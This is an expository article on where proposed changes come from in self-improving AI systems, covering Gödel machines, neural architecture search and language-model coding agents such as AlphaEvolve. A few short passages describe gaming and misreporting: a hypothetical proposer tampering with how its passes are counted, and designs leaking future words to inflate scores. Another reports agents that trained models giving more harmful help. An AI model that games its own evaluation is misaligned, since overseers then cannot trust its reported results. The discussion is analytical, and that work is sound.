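# Where Proposed Changes Come From in AI Systems That Improve Themselves

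## Proposing, checking and keeping a change

A self-improving AI system helps make its own next version. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, when the statistician I. J. Good imagined machines that would design better machines. Its strong form, in which each improvement makes further ones easier, is called recursive self-improvement. In the systems researchers have built so far, something proposes a change to the system, something else decides whether to keep it, and the two steps repeat.

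A coding agent is a language model inside a program that gives it software tasks, runs the commands it writes and returns the output. Suppose one solves 20 of the 100 bug-fixing tasks in a test. The logs show that many of its other attempts fail because it rewrites a whole file to change one line and damages other lines. The agent then receives those logs, its own source code and an instruction to suggest an improvement, and it writes a new tool that replaces only the lines the agent specifies. A copy of the agent with this tool attempts the same 100 tasks. The system keeps the copy if it solves 27, but discards it and requests another idea if it solves 19. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system much like this one in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their first agent had only two tools, one for running shell commands and one for editing whole files.

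Before the test, the new tool is a *candidate change*, a proposed modification that nobody has yet decided to keep. The version that solved 20 tasks is its *parent*. The *proposer* is whatever produced the candidate, here the language model. The *filter* is whatever accepts or rejects it, here the 100 tasks and the rule that the score must rise. The tool is part of the agent's *scaffold*, the code and prompts around a language model that turn its outputs into actions. Some systems also keep an *archive* of earlier versions to use as parents, so a version that scores 18 can still lead, through later changes, to one that scores 40.

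Suppose the loop prompted the proposer a thousand times for one improvement, with the same parent and logs each time. Perhaps 400 answers would add file-editing tools, 250 would make the agent attempt each task several times, and one would tamper with how the program counts its passes. These frequencies estimate the *proposal distribution*, which is the probability of each candidate change given the current system and the proposer's inputs. The *search space* is the set of changes the proposer can express. If the loop lets the model edit only the agent's prompt, the search space excludes new tools, and no number of attempts will produce one. If the model can edit Python code, the space includes almost any program, though most are so improbable that nobody will ever see them.

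Published work often treats the two steps as one. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), uses "improver" for the whole mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. A single term is convenient for classifying systems, but it hides which part of the mechanism produced a good or bad result.

### What a change can touch

A candidate change can alter the scaffold, the training data, the network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections), or its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold, made up of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The file-editing tool changes one component of Σ and leaves θ unchanged. Changes to Σ are typically faster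 to make and easier to undo. Changes to θ take more computing and more time, but they affect everything the model does.

Agents that edit their own code or scaffold mostly leave the language model's weights fixed. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) says that in work on software agents, recursive self-improvement now refers to loops that improve something outside a frozen model, and *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes most earlier systems as rewriting their prompts, answers or code. In the wider field, however, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorted 1,250 papers and put 340 of them in a category for systems that update their own weights using data, rewards or teaching signals they generate. Some agents also train other models. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten frontier models each spent six days further training the same base model.

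Fixed weights particularly affect the proposing step. The language model that wrote the file-editing tool will also write the next candidate. If its weights don't change, its proposals can change only through its input and the tools available to it, so its underlying tendencies carry over from one round to the next.

### The Gödel machine

The early reference case has the strictest filter anyone has devised. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program with two parts that run side by side. One part deals with the outside world. The other, the proof searcher, generates pairs, each consisting of some code that would rewrite the machine and an attempted proof that the rewrite is worth making. Worth, or utility, usually means expected future reward:

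u = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) ]

Here r is the reward at each time step, T is the end of the machine's life and E is the expected value, given the present state of the machine and its surroundings. The machine executes a rewrite only after it has proved, from axioms about its own hardware, software and environment, that

u(rewrite now) > u(leave the program as it is).

The proof searcher proposes rewrites, and only those for which it proves the theorem are accepted. An accepted rewrite may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

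If the machine leaves its program as it is, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. A proof that it should switch now is therefore also a proof that it should not wait. Schmidhuber calls the resulting changes globally optimal. The result holds relative to the chosen utility function, and only if the axioms are consistent.

The Gödel machine's candidate changes come from proof techniques, which are programs that output proofs and can also write the rewrite itself. The initial searcher starts with a probability distribution over these techniques. In Schmidhuber's example, a technique of length l in a language with K instructions has probability K^−l, so the search tries short programs first. Phase i of the search runs every technique whose probability is at least 2^−i, and gives each one a number of steps equal to 2^i times its probability. With ten instructions, a technique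 three instructions long has a probability of one in a thousand and first runs in phase 10. A technique six instructions long has a probability of one in a million and first runs in phase 20, when the total number of steps allowed is about a thousand times larger than in phase 10.

Schmidhuber shows that a proof technique needing f steps to reach its proof will succeed within a time proportional to f divided by the technique's probability under the proposal distribution. The machine accepts only rewrites that have a proof, but because its lifetime is finite, the proposal distribution determines which provable rewrites it will ever reach. The machine can also change that distribution if it first proves that the change is beneficial.

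A Gödel machine must ignore real improvements whose benefit it cannot prove. There will always be true statements it cannot prove, because the logician Kurt Gödel, after whom the machine is named, showed that this holds for any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic. A machine with limited time and memory must also ignore improvements whose benefit it cannot prove soon enough.

### Why tests replaced proofs

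For a modern coding agent, that second restriction would rule out nearly everything. Whether the file-editing tool helps depends on how a particular language model responds to the tool's description and on what tasks arrive next. No known set of axioms covers either. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that a testing tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) recounts that a working Gödel machine remained out of reach. Later systems relaxed the requirement from proof to measured results.

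Measurement was the older practice. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built around 1980, rewrote its own rules of thumb, but Ren and colleagues report that it relied heavily on its user to interpret the results and prune the unproductive ones. In the 1990s Schmidhuber and others worked with the success-story algorithm, which let a learner modify itself and periodically undid any modification that had not been followed by a measured acceleration in reward.

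Unlike a proof, a test can favour a change by chance. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculated how often this would happen in a loop where no proposal is better than the original. Suppose the loop scores the original and then 99 candidates, each with independent random error, and accepts any candidate that beats the highest score so far. The i-th score is the highest so far with probability 1/i, so the expected number of acceptances is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2. The loop would record about four improvements and a rising score, although true performance had not changed. Real loops reuse the same tasks, so their errors are correlated and the number will differ; with perfectly correlated errors, the loop would accept nothing. The standard remedy is a final test on tasks not used for selection. Of the 90 studies in their sample that call their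 own loops recursive self-improvement, 54 report such a test.

### Where candidates come from

The simplest way to propose a change is to make a random edit. A person lists the options, for instance how many layers a network may have and which of them may connect, and a program alters one at random. The list fixes the search space, and the person usually sets the probabilities too. A trained sampler draws from a similar list but learns which options to favour. In Barret Zoph and Quoc Le's architecture search, a controller network proposes designs for other networks and learns from how well those designs perform. Ren and colleagues place this search among the forerunners of today's agents.

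A gradient, by contrast, is calculated directly from a network and a measure of its error. It gives the direction in which to adjust all the weights slightly at once so that the error falls. Each batch of data produces only one candidate change, and ordinary training applies it immediately, without testing whether to accept it. The change depends on the data and the error measure, so whoever chooses those does much to determine what is proposed.

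A language model can propose any change it can write. *Evolution through Large Models*, which *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* cites as an early case, used models trained on code to supply the mutations in an evolutionary search. The probability of each mutation now depends on the model's training and the text it is given, and nobody has written these probabilities down.

Systems also draw on their own earlier output. In self-play, a program creates its own opponents or exercises and trains on the results, so the training data for each round depends on how the current version behaves. An error in that version can end up in the data used to train the next one.

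The remaining source is people, who still take part in loops that look automatic. In *iCoder-27B* (2026), the developers supplied the initial expertise in executable form and an agent made the concrete decisions about developing the model. AI systems at OpenAI run training experiments under human direction, according to an employee's account in Scribner (2026), *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*. *RSI Arena* cites Anthropic's own estimate that its models lead about a quarter of the company's AI research and development.

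Most real systems combine several of these. In *RSI Arena*, people chose the base model and the budget, language models planned the training, and gradient updates changed the weights.

### Before the filter acts

A filter can select only from the candidates it receives. Which properties of the finished system does the proposer fix before filtering begins, and is safety one of them?

One recent experiment comes close to varying the proposer alone. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave four sizes of one model family, from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, the same tools for reading their weights, writing new values and testing the result. The researchers blocked gradients, so every new value had to come from the model's own reasoning. In one task, each model worked on a copy of itself that the researchers had damaged by overwriting eight rows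 of a single weight matrix with noise. The smallest model made no edit. The two middle sizes submitted edits that left the copy solving nothing. The largest found the damage and raised the copy's score on unseen problems from zero to 33 percent.

The models also edited their own intact weights. Every edit the 4-billion-parameter model tested cut its score to zero. It withdrew them all, so its filter worked but the model did not improve. The largest model's best edit added 6.6 percentage points on 490 unseen mathematics problems, although it made its gains on this task under a shorter answer limit that left time for more tests. The comparison is also flawed because each model decided whether to submit its edit, which made it part of its own filter. The 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that its tests did not support, and its score fell from 47.5 percent to zero.

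Those results concern ability, while *RSI Arena* offers a first indication about safety. The task given to its ten agents did not mention safety, and three of the models they trained gave more harmful help than the base model on StrongREJECT, a test of how models respond to dangerous requests. A safety check inside the loop could have rejected those three models, but a safer way of training them would still have had to come from the agents' proposals.

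## Architecture search and the hand-built space of options

Until the mid-2010s, people designed most successful neural-network architectures by hand. In neural architecture search, a program proposes an architecture, trains a network with it, measures the network's accuracy and then proposes another architecture. *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) sorts the methods by their search space, their search strategy and how they estimate performance. These three categories roughly match the space, the proposer and the filter.

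In architecture search, the search program usually stays the same while its designs improve, so this is not self-improvement in the full sense. But researchers ran several proposers over the same space with the same test, and the results help separate the space's contribution from the proposer's.

### A space small enough to count

Most architecture search programs design a cell, a small block that they repeat many times inside a fixed outer frame, because searching over entire networks would involve too many choices. A cell is a graph of a few nodes. In the simplest version, each node applies one operation from a list to the output of one earlier node.

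Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, cut such a space down until they could train everything in it. Their cells had two nodes and four possible operations. Node 1 can only read the cell's input, so it has 1 × 4 = 4 versions. Node 2 can read either the cell's input or node 1, so it has 2 × 4 = 8. That makes 32 cells. With n nodes and k operations the count is

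n! × kⁿ

and it grows fast. Eight nodes and four operations already give about 2.6 billion cells. A space for image networks that became a standard test bed has about 10⁹ versions of each cell and two cells to design, or 10¹⁸ architectures.

People fix everything else, including how many cells to stack, how wide to make them and how to train the result. They also rule out in advance the designs that would fail to run, so in a hand-built space the candidates' *viability*, the share that yield a working system, is close to 100 percent.

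### A controller that writes designs

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used a small recurrent network, the controller, as their trained sampler. It generates a design one token at a time. For each layer of an image network, it picks a filter height and a filter width, each from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. At each step it computes a probability for every option, draws one, and feeds it into the next step. The probability of a whole design is the product of the probabilities of the options drawn, so this proposal distribution can be written down.

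The controller improves by policy gradient, a method that makes choices more probable when they precede high rewards:

∇J ≈ (1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ) · (Rₖ − b)

J is the expected reward, θ stands for the controller's weights, m is the number of designs in the batch, and aₜ is the t-th token of design k. Rₖ is the reward for that design, which Zoph and Le set to the cube of its best recent validation accuracy. The baseline b is a running average of earlier results. If b is 0.75, a reward of 0.80 raises the probability of every token in the design, and a reward of 0.70 lowers it. Every token in a design gets the same credit, so it takes many designs to tell which tokens are useful.

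The controller tried 12,800 networks, with 800 training at a time on 800 processors. The survey *Neural Architecture Search: Insights from 1000 Papers* (2023) reports that the search took two weeks and credits its result with starting the modern revival of the field. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the best network had an error rate of 3.65 percent after Zoph and Le widened its layers by hand following the search. The best human design in the comparison had an error rate of 3.46 percent.

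They had also shaped the space in ways that affected the results. Their basic version had no skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the layers directly after it. They added these as an option, along with rules that feed the image to any layer with no input and pad layers of mismatched size. One network the controller then designed had an error rate of 5.50 percent. Removing its skip connections raised the rate to 7.97 percent.

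### Mutation with a fixed lifespan

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, replaced the trained controller with random edits. Their program starts with 100 random architectures and trains them all. It then repeats a short cycle:

1. Draw 25 architectures at random from the 100 and take the most accurate as the parent.
2. Copy the parent and make one random change. Either swap one operation for another from the list, or reconnect one input to a different node.
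3. Train the copy and add it to the population.
4. Remove the oldest architecture, however well it scored.

Two cells with five pairs of operations each give 20 places to make a swap. The list has eight operations, so each place has seven alternatives, and a parent has at most 140 variants one swap away. The proposer has no information about which variants are promising, so only the choice of parent directs the search.

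Earlier evolutionary programs usually removed the worst architecture in the sample. Removing the oldest instead means each design lasts exactly 100 cycles, and its features survive only if its descendants also score well when the program trains them from scratch. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues compared this method with a reinforcement-learning controller and pure random search, running each five times with 20,000 networks per run and identical training code. Evolution, whose mutation rule involves no learning, was ahead early on and finished about level with the trained controller. Both beat random search.

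### Gradients over a list of operations

Both methods had to train thousands of separate networks. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, avoided that by running all the options at once. Wherever a cell would apply one operation, theirs applies a weighted mix:

mixed output = Σₒ [ exp(αₒ) / Σₒ′ exp(αₒ′) ] · o(x)

Each operation o on the list has an adjustable number αₒ, and the fraction turns these numbers into shares that add up to 1. With three operations and every α at zero, each operation has a share of one third. If training raises the first α to 1, the shares become about 58, 21 and 21 percent.

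A small change in α now causes a small change in the network's error, so calculus gives the direction of improvement. The program alternates between adjusting the α values to reduce the error on validation data and adjusting the network's weights to reduce the error on training data. When it adjusts α, it uses a single training step to estimate how the weights would respond. At the end it keeps only the operations with the largest shares.

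Keeping the two sets of data apart was essential. When Liu, Simonyan and Yang adjusted α and the weights together on all the data, one version of the search ended with 4.16 percent error on CIFAR-10, worse than picking designs at random. With the data kept separate, the search reached 2.76 percent error after four processor-days. Earlier searches by reinforcement learning and evolution had taken 2,000 and 3,150 processor-days for slightly better results.

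DARTS changed how much compute a search needed far more than what it could find, because gradient updates can shift weight among the listed operations but cannot add new ones.

### Random search as the control

Liu, Simonyan and Yang also reported that the best of 24 random architectures from their search space for image models had an error rate of 3.29 percent, only about half a percentage point worse than DARTS. They said this reflected the importance of the search space's design. Others soon took up the result.

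Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search a fairer trial, using two versions. The simpler one draws architectures at random, trains each one briefly, gives the top quarter four times as much training, and repeats. On CIFAR-10 it evaluated more than 700 architectures in nine processor-days and reached 3.03 percent error. The other borrows weight sharing, in which all candidates use one set of weights, so the program can score a design without training it from scratch. It reached 2.85 percent error, compared with 2.78 percent for their own rerun of DARTS, which used nearly the same total computation.

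On Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, models are scored by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. Random search with weight sharing scored 55.5 in one run and 56.5 in another, while DARTS scored 55.7 as published and 55.9 when rerun. The two random-search runs differed from each other by more than either differed from DARTS. Li and Talwalkar also found that none of 12 architecture-search papers published at leading conferences since 2018 supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

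Their random search still selected the best of hundreds of designs. Yu and colleagues removed that selection step by using a single random draw as the baseline. They ran each search method ten times with different random seeds and compared its chosen design with the randomly drawn one, training both in full. Besides DARTS, they tested ENAS, a descendant of Zoph and Le's controller that needs less compute, and NAO, which learns to predict how well a design will perform. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the method were no different from random.

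| Method | CIFAR-10 error rate, % | p | Penn Treebank perplexity | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random design | 3.56 ± 0.19 | – | 60.1 ± 0.7 | – |
| NAO | 3.14 ± 0.17 | <0.01 | 62.0 ± 2.0 | 0.02 |
| ENAS | 3.21 ± 0.11 | 0.01 | 59.9 ± 1.9 | 0.73 |
| DARTS | 3.38 ± 0.23 | 0.20 | 60.6 ± 2.5 | 0.62 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the search methods do about as well as random selection. The text results support this, though NAO did worse than random. For images, the p-values favour ENAS and NAO, but the gain is small: the best method cut the error rate from 3.56 to 3.14 percent, about an eighth. The rest of the performance came from the search space and the training recipe. Both were the same for every method, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

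Proposers may still matter. In the 32-cell space, where Yu and colleagues knew the true ranking, no method found the best cell and DARTS never found one of the top five. They attributed much of this failure to weight sharing, which produced a ranking of these cells that had essentially no correlation with the true one, so the samplers were learning from scores that were close to noise.

They then turned to NASBench-101, a catalogue of 423,624 image architectures with known accuracies, where designs differ much more. With weight sharing, ENAS had a 7 percent chance of beating a random search on the same budget, but the chance rose to 90 percent when it learned from true accuracies. On the same catalogue, *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports that even the best of 2,000 random designs averaged half a point below the best available choice. A good sampler helps when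 the space contains bad designs and the scores are accurate enough to identify them. The popular cell spaces contained few bad designs because experts had already removed them.

### Opening the space to raw mathematics

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) tested a search space from which people had removed few options. It replaced the list of layers with 65 mathematical operations, roughly those a student meets by the end of high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number. The list includes no neural networks or gradients. Each candidate is a short program with three parts, which set up memory, make a prediction, and learn from the correct answer. Mutations insert or delete an instruction, change one of an instruction's arguments, or replace a whole part with random instructions.

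Useful programs turned out to be extremely rare. Real, Liang and colleagues generated random programs for fitting a straight-line relationship, about the easiest task in machine learning. Although they made the search easier by allowing only the necessary operations and fixing the program's length, only one program in 10 million matched a standard hand-written method. For other simple tasks, as few as one in 10¹² did. Their software could test up to 10,000 programs a second on one processor core. At that speed, it would find a match about every 17 minutes for the straight-line task, and about every three years for the task where matches were rarest.

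The choice of proposer mattered a great deal here. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the easiest task, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder. On data with a nonlinear pattern, random search found no solution, while evolution found a two-layer neural network together with the code to train it by gradient descent. Evolution could build on intermediate programs, each slightly better than its parent, whereas random search had to find the whole program at once.

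With the full list of operations and thousands of processors, 13 of 20 experiments beat a simple hand-designed network on held-out tasks. The best program distinguished pairs of CIFAR-10 classes with 84.06 percent accuracy, against 82.22 percent for the hand-designed network. That is impressive for a search that began with empty programs, but it rediscovered techniques people already had. The space also had unintended limits. It could not express convolutions, the standard operation for images, and it excluded methods that work on batches because programs handled one example at a time.

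### Notations in which small edits mean something

Researchers had run into this sparseness decades earlier. Douglas Lenat's AM (1976) explored elementary mathematics by editing definitions of concepts and keeping the interesting results. Automated mathematicians seemed likely to follow, but none did. In the early 1980s, Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* examined why AM had done as well as it did.

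Part of their answer was the notation. AM stored its concepts as short functions in LISP, a programming language with roots in mathematics, so a small edit to a function tended to produce another meaningful mathematical idea. For example, a function can test whether two lists are equal by comparing their first items, then their second items, and so on. Deleting the comparison but keeping the stepping leaves a function that tests whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of number.

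That luck did not extend to the program's heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search, which Lenat also wanted it to improve. Each heuristic was a large block of LISP code, and a random edit to it usually produced nonsense. For the successor, EURISKO, Lenat designed a language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots for its conditions, actions and other properties, so that a change to one slot was again likely to give a sensible variant.

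Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, described the lesson as a need for close coupling between the form of a representation and its meaning. The coupling also has to last, because a program that builds new concepts from its earlier ones can reach concepts that its notation no longer fits, even if the first few hundred edits all made sense.

Much of the intelligence in AM and EURISKO came from the language Lenat chose, just as much of the accuracy in cell-based search came from the list of operations. Choosing a language or a list of operations is a less obvious form of human input than a reward or a test, because it works by making some proposals easy to reach.

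### Language models as designers

By 2023, language models had begun to write architectures in ordinary code. Random edits to such code mostly fail, but the models have been trained on human programs, so their edits tend to make sense.

Xu, Liu and colleagues built the most fully documented example, ASI-ARCH, described in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025). It searches for variants of linear attention, a cheaper form of the mechanism that lets a language model relate each word to earlier ones. In each round, the program draws a parent from its ten best designs and gives a language model that parent, four other good designs, and notes from research papers. The model explains an idea and writes the code for it. Before any training, the program uses other model calls to check that the idea is new and the code is sound, and it returns failures for revision.

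ASI-ARCH trained 1,773 designs as very small models, and 1,350 of them (76 percent) beat DeltaNet, the human-designed baseline, on both measured performance and a language model's judgement of quality. That bar is low, because a design exactly as good as DeltaNet would beat it on any one noisy measurement about half the time. Xu and colleagues picked about 150 designs to train at 17 times the size and kept 105 that beat the existing designs in their comparison. They then trained five at a still larger scale. The best of the five scored an average of 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet across a set of benchmarks, while Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, scored 0.34 points higher. But the five designs trained 18 to 32 percent more slowly than DeltaNet and used 1.4 to 2 times the memory.

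Xu and colleagues also had a language model label where each component of every design came from.

| Source of the idea | All 1,773 designs | The 105 kept |
|---|---|---|
| Human research papers | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| The system's own earlier experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| Original to the model | 10.1% | 6.6% |

Human papers lead partly because the program puts them into the prompt every round. The difference between the columns is more informative, with ideas from the system's own experiments more common among the successes and original ideas less common. The best designs mostly recombine familiar parts, such as gates that control how much information passes. *ArchEval v0.5* (2026) found something similar when agents designed computer hardware. Only one of the 72 submissions with new code proposed a genuinely new mechanism, and it made performance worse.

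ASI-ARCH had no fixed list of options and could in principle write almost any layer, but in practice its proposals stayed near the literature. Instead of people setting explicit limits on the search, the model's training and the contents of the prompt now make some proposals more likely than others.

Viability also depends on the surrounding program. Xu and colleagues gave the same language model to ASI-ARCH and to OpenEvolve, a general program for evolving code, similar to Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Viability was 37.4 percent in ASI-ARCH and 8.3 percent in OpenEvolve. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) reports a larger effect. In its system, Genesys, language models build designs through genetic programming, which splits each design into parts that can be revised separately. This raised the rate of successful designs by about 86 percentage points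 over direct prompting, so direct prompting can have succeeded at most about 14 percent of the time. Genesys produced 1,162 new designs, and 1,062 of them completed training. Lenat's point about notation seems to hold for language models too.

A large rise in accuracy from a poor start is little evidence of how good the proposals were. In *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026), a language model picks an earlier hypothesis to build on and writes a new architecture from it. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 18.91 to 94.11 percent, but guessing would score 10 percent, and a single random cell from the older hand-built space averaged 96.44 percent. That average is not directly comparable with the newer system's results, because the newer system was looking for lightweight networks.

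Some recent systems go back to a fixed list of options but have a language model write it. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), the language model lays out a design with 10 to 20 slots and suggests 4 to 8 alternatives for each, which gives between a million and 10¹⁸ possible architectures. An evolutionary program then searches these using at most 160 evaluations, with random mutation proposing each candidate.

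### What a fixed list rules out

The recurrent cells that DARTS searched receive the current word and a summary of the words before it. No combination of options lets a cell read the next word, which it has to predict. A language model writing attention code can give a network access to the next word by leaving out one masking step, on purpose or by accident. The network would then get an excellent score but be useless for predicting words it hasn't been given.

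Xu and colleagues therefore use several checks that the recurrent space did not need. They verify the masking before training, stop runs whose error is suspiciously low, and discard any design whose training loss is more than 10 percent below the baseline. At larger scale, they also alter later words to confirm that the network's processing of earlier ones does not change.

None of the options in a cell-based space touches the code that measures accuracy, so a search over cells cannot propose tampering with its own score. If even one proposal in a thousand did so, a search as long as Zoph and Le's would produce about 13 of them, and the filter would have to catch every one. Ruling out such proposals entirely is the attraction of limiting what an agent may edit. But the protection covers only what the list of options describes, and a list of convolutions does not limit what a network learns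 from its training data.

A hand-built space also excludes good changes, and nobody can say in advance which ones. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, followed a single agent that made quick early gains, then went through dozens of hypotheses without progress. It recovered when it was able to take more kinds of action, with the same language model. That is one run, but it shows why developers will be tempted to widen the space whenever a search stalls.

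Zoph and Le's search space for language models contained about 6 × 10¹⁶ recurrent cells. It did not include the transformer, which appeared the next year and has dominated language modelling ever since.

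## Language models as the source of code changes

Joel Lehman and colleagues' *Evolution through Large Models* (2022) replaced random mutation with a language model to evolve programs that control simulated robots. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) applied the idea to open problems in mathematics. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) traces today's evolutionary coding agents to these two works.

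FunSearch evolved one Python function of 10 to 20 lines, needed millions of samples and gained nothing from larger models. Its successor, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), edits whole files, hundreds of lines long and in any programming language. It needs only thousands of samples and improves with a stronger model.

### One proposal from start to finish

Novikov and colleagues illustrate the process with a program that trains an image classifier. The user supplies the complete program and a function called evaluate that returns the program's scores. Special comments mark the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change. Here the blocks contain the network and its training settings, while evaluate sits outside them. A proposal therefore cannot rewrite evaluate, but evaluate does run the code in the blocks, which can be almost anything.

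One proposal then goes through these steps:

1. The archive supplies a parent and some other stored programs. The parent here is a network with three residual blocks (groups of layers with a skip connection) and 86.2 percent accuracy. The other program is a simpler network with 79.6 percent.
2. The system assembles a prompt. It contains an instruction to act as an expert software developer, both programs with their scores, the rules for writing edits and a request for a new idea.
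3. One of two models answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash is faster and increases the number of ideas. Gemini 2.0 Pro is stronger and contributes occasional better ones.
4. The answer begins with a short argument that the network is too small and needs protection against overfitting. Two edits follow, each giving the exact lines to find and the lines to put in their place. One increases the residual blocks from three to six. The other switches to a training method that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.
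5. AlphaEvolve applies the edits to a copy of the parent and runs evaluate. Users can put cheap tests first, so that weak candidates never reach the expensive ones.
6. The new program enters the archive with its scores, where it can become a parent or an example in a later prompt.

Large changes build up over many such rounds. In the work on faster matrix multiplication, 15 mutations altered one program's optimiser, starting values and measure of error. That work also produced a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous method, which was 56 years old.

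### What shapes the proposal distribution

A proposal in such a system is a random draw:

change ~ π( · | d, s, c ; θ)

Here d is the problem description, s is the parent, c is everything else in the prompt, and θ is the model's weights. The filter, which does not appear in this expression, affects later proposals only through the programs it lets into s and c.

Results depend heavily on the language model's weights. One test problem is to pack 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Assumpção and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 models, a generation newer than AlphaEvolve's. They repeatedly gave the models the same trivial starting program, with no archive or feedback, and still beat AlphaEvolve's published result.

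Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, came close to measuring the distribution of programs a model writes from a fixed prompt. They took the saved prompts from 36 moments when a search had found a new best program, and ran each prompt ten more times. The new programs almost always ran, and essentially none reproduced the original. The median replay reached 76 percent of the original score. The prompts therefore made fairly good programs likely, but setting the record also took some luck.

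**The parent.** Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, choose parents by a weight that combines a program's score with how often the search has already used it:

w = σ(λ(F − F₀)) × 1 / (1 + N)

F is the program's score, F₀ is the median score and N is the number of children the program already has. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and λ sets how strongly the score affects the weight. A program at the median with no children has a weight of 0.5. A program far above the median has a first factor close to 1, but if it has nine children, its weight is only about 0.1, so the search picks the median program with no children about five times as often. On circle packing, this rule did better than always choosing the best program, a strategy that improved quickly and then stalled. Always returning to the initial program did worst.

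CodeEvolve has two operators, or fixed kinds of proposal step, which differ in how they choose the parent program and what they put in the prompt. *Depth exploitation*, which it uses 70 percent of the time, favours high-ranking parents. In a full population of 40, the best program is the parent in 23 percent of draws and the worst in 0.6 percent. The prompt includes all of the parent's ancestors, which encourages small refinements. In *meta-prompting exploration*, all 40 programs are equally likely to be the parent. A second language model reads the parent and its old prompt and writes a new prompt, which the main model then uses without seeing the ancestors.

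Either operator can also add three other stored programs as inspiration. Their value depends on the problem. On the problem with 32 circles, combining prompt rewriting with inspirations worked best, but using either one alone did worse than using neither. On a problem about bounding an inequality, rewriting alone did best and inspirations alone did worst.

Novikov and colleagues found that scoring programs on several metrics often improved results on the one they cared about. They suggest that programs that do well on different metrics tend to be built differently, so including them in prompts leads to more varied proposals. If so, adding metrics to the filter improved results by changing the prompts given to the language model.

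Temperature controls how often a model picks its most likely next token. At temperature T, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 90 and 10 percent at T = 1, they have about 96 and 4 percent at CodeEvolve's setting of 0.7. CodeEvolve also keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping once their combined probability reaches 95 percent, which would eliminate the second token here.

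CodeEvolve sends 80 percent of its requests to a fast model and 20 percent to a stronger one. ShinkaEvolve adjusts each model's share during the search, according to how much its edits improve on the parent programs. It credits an improvement of size x with eˣ − 1 and a failure with zero, so an improvement of 2 counts almost four times as much as an improvement of 1. This favours models that propose bold changes. The benefit is uncertain, since Lange and colleagues call it significant in one place and slight in another.

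The format in which a language model writes its answer may affect the changes it proposes. On one programming-contest task, Pelleriti and colleagues counted lines that brought back deleted code with only a number changed. These made up 20 percent of a DeepSeek model's code changes when it wrote search-and-replace edits, and 2 percent when it rewrote the whole program.

### What the models tend to propose

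Pelleriti and colleagues collected 121 runs from four systems, covering five language models and more than 10,000 edits, and used another model to label each edit. The most common type of edit changed numerical constants. Edits that added or removed a software library had 3.58 times the odds of raising the score, but there were only 104 of them, and the labeling model and a human checker agreed least on this label. The 1,075 edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm had 1.55 times the odds.

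Language models are an inefficient way to adjust constants. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and used a standard numerical optimiser to adjust their constants, with 24 tests per program. In 13 of the 15 cases compared, the adjusted programs matched or beat the best program of the whole run. The language model had mostly been useful earlier in those runs, when it supplied the structure.

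The starting program also limits which changes the model proposes. Lange and colleagues started from another agent's best solutions to ten programming-contest problems and raised the scores by about 2.3 percent on average. The new programs stayed close to the old ones, although the top human entries were much better on many of the problems.

### AlphaEvolve with parts removed

Novikov and colleagues removed five parts of AlphaEvolve, one at a time. They tested all five removals on matrix multiplication and two on kissing numbers, where the aim is to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central one, all touching it.

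| Part removed | What the system did instead | What it lost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Gave the model the initial program every time | The chance to build on earlier gains | Both problems |
| Context | Left problem-specific material out of the prompt | Guidance about the problem | Both problems |
| Prompt rewriting | Used no prompts written by the model | Instructions adapted during the search | Matrix multiplication |
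| Whole-file editing | Let the model change only the measure of error | Changes to the optimiser, starting values and settings | Matrix multiplication |
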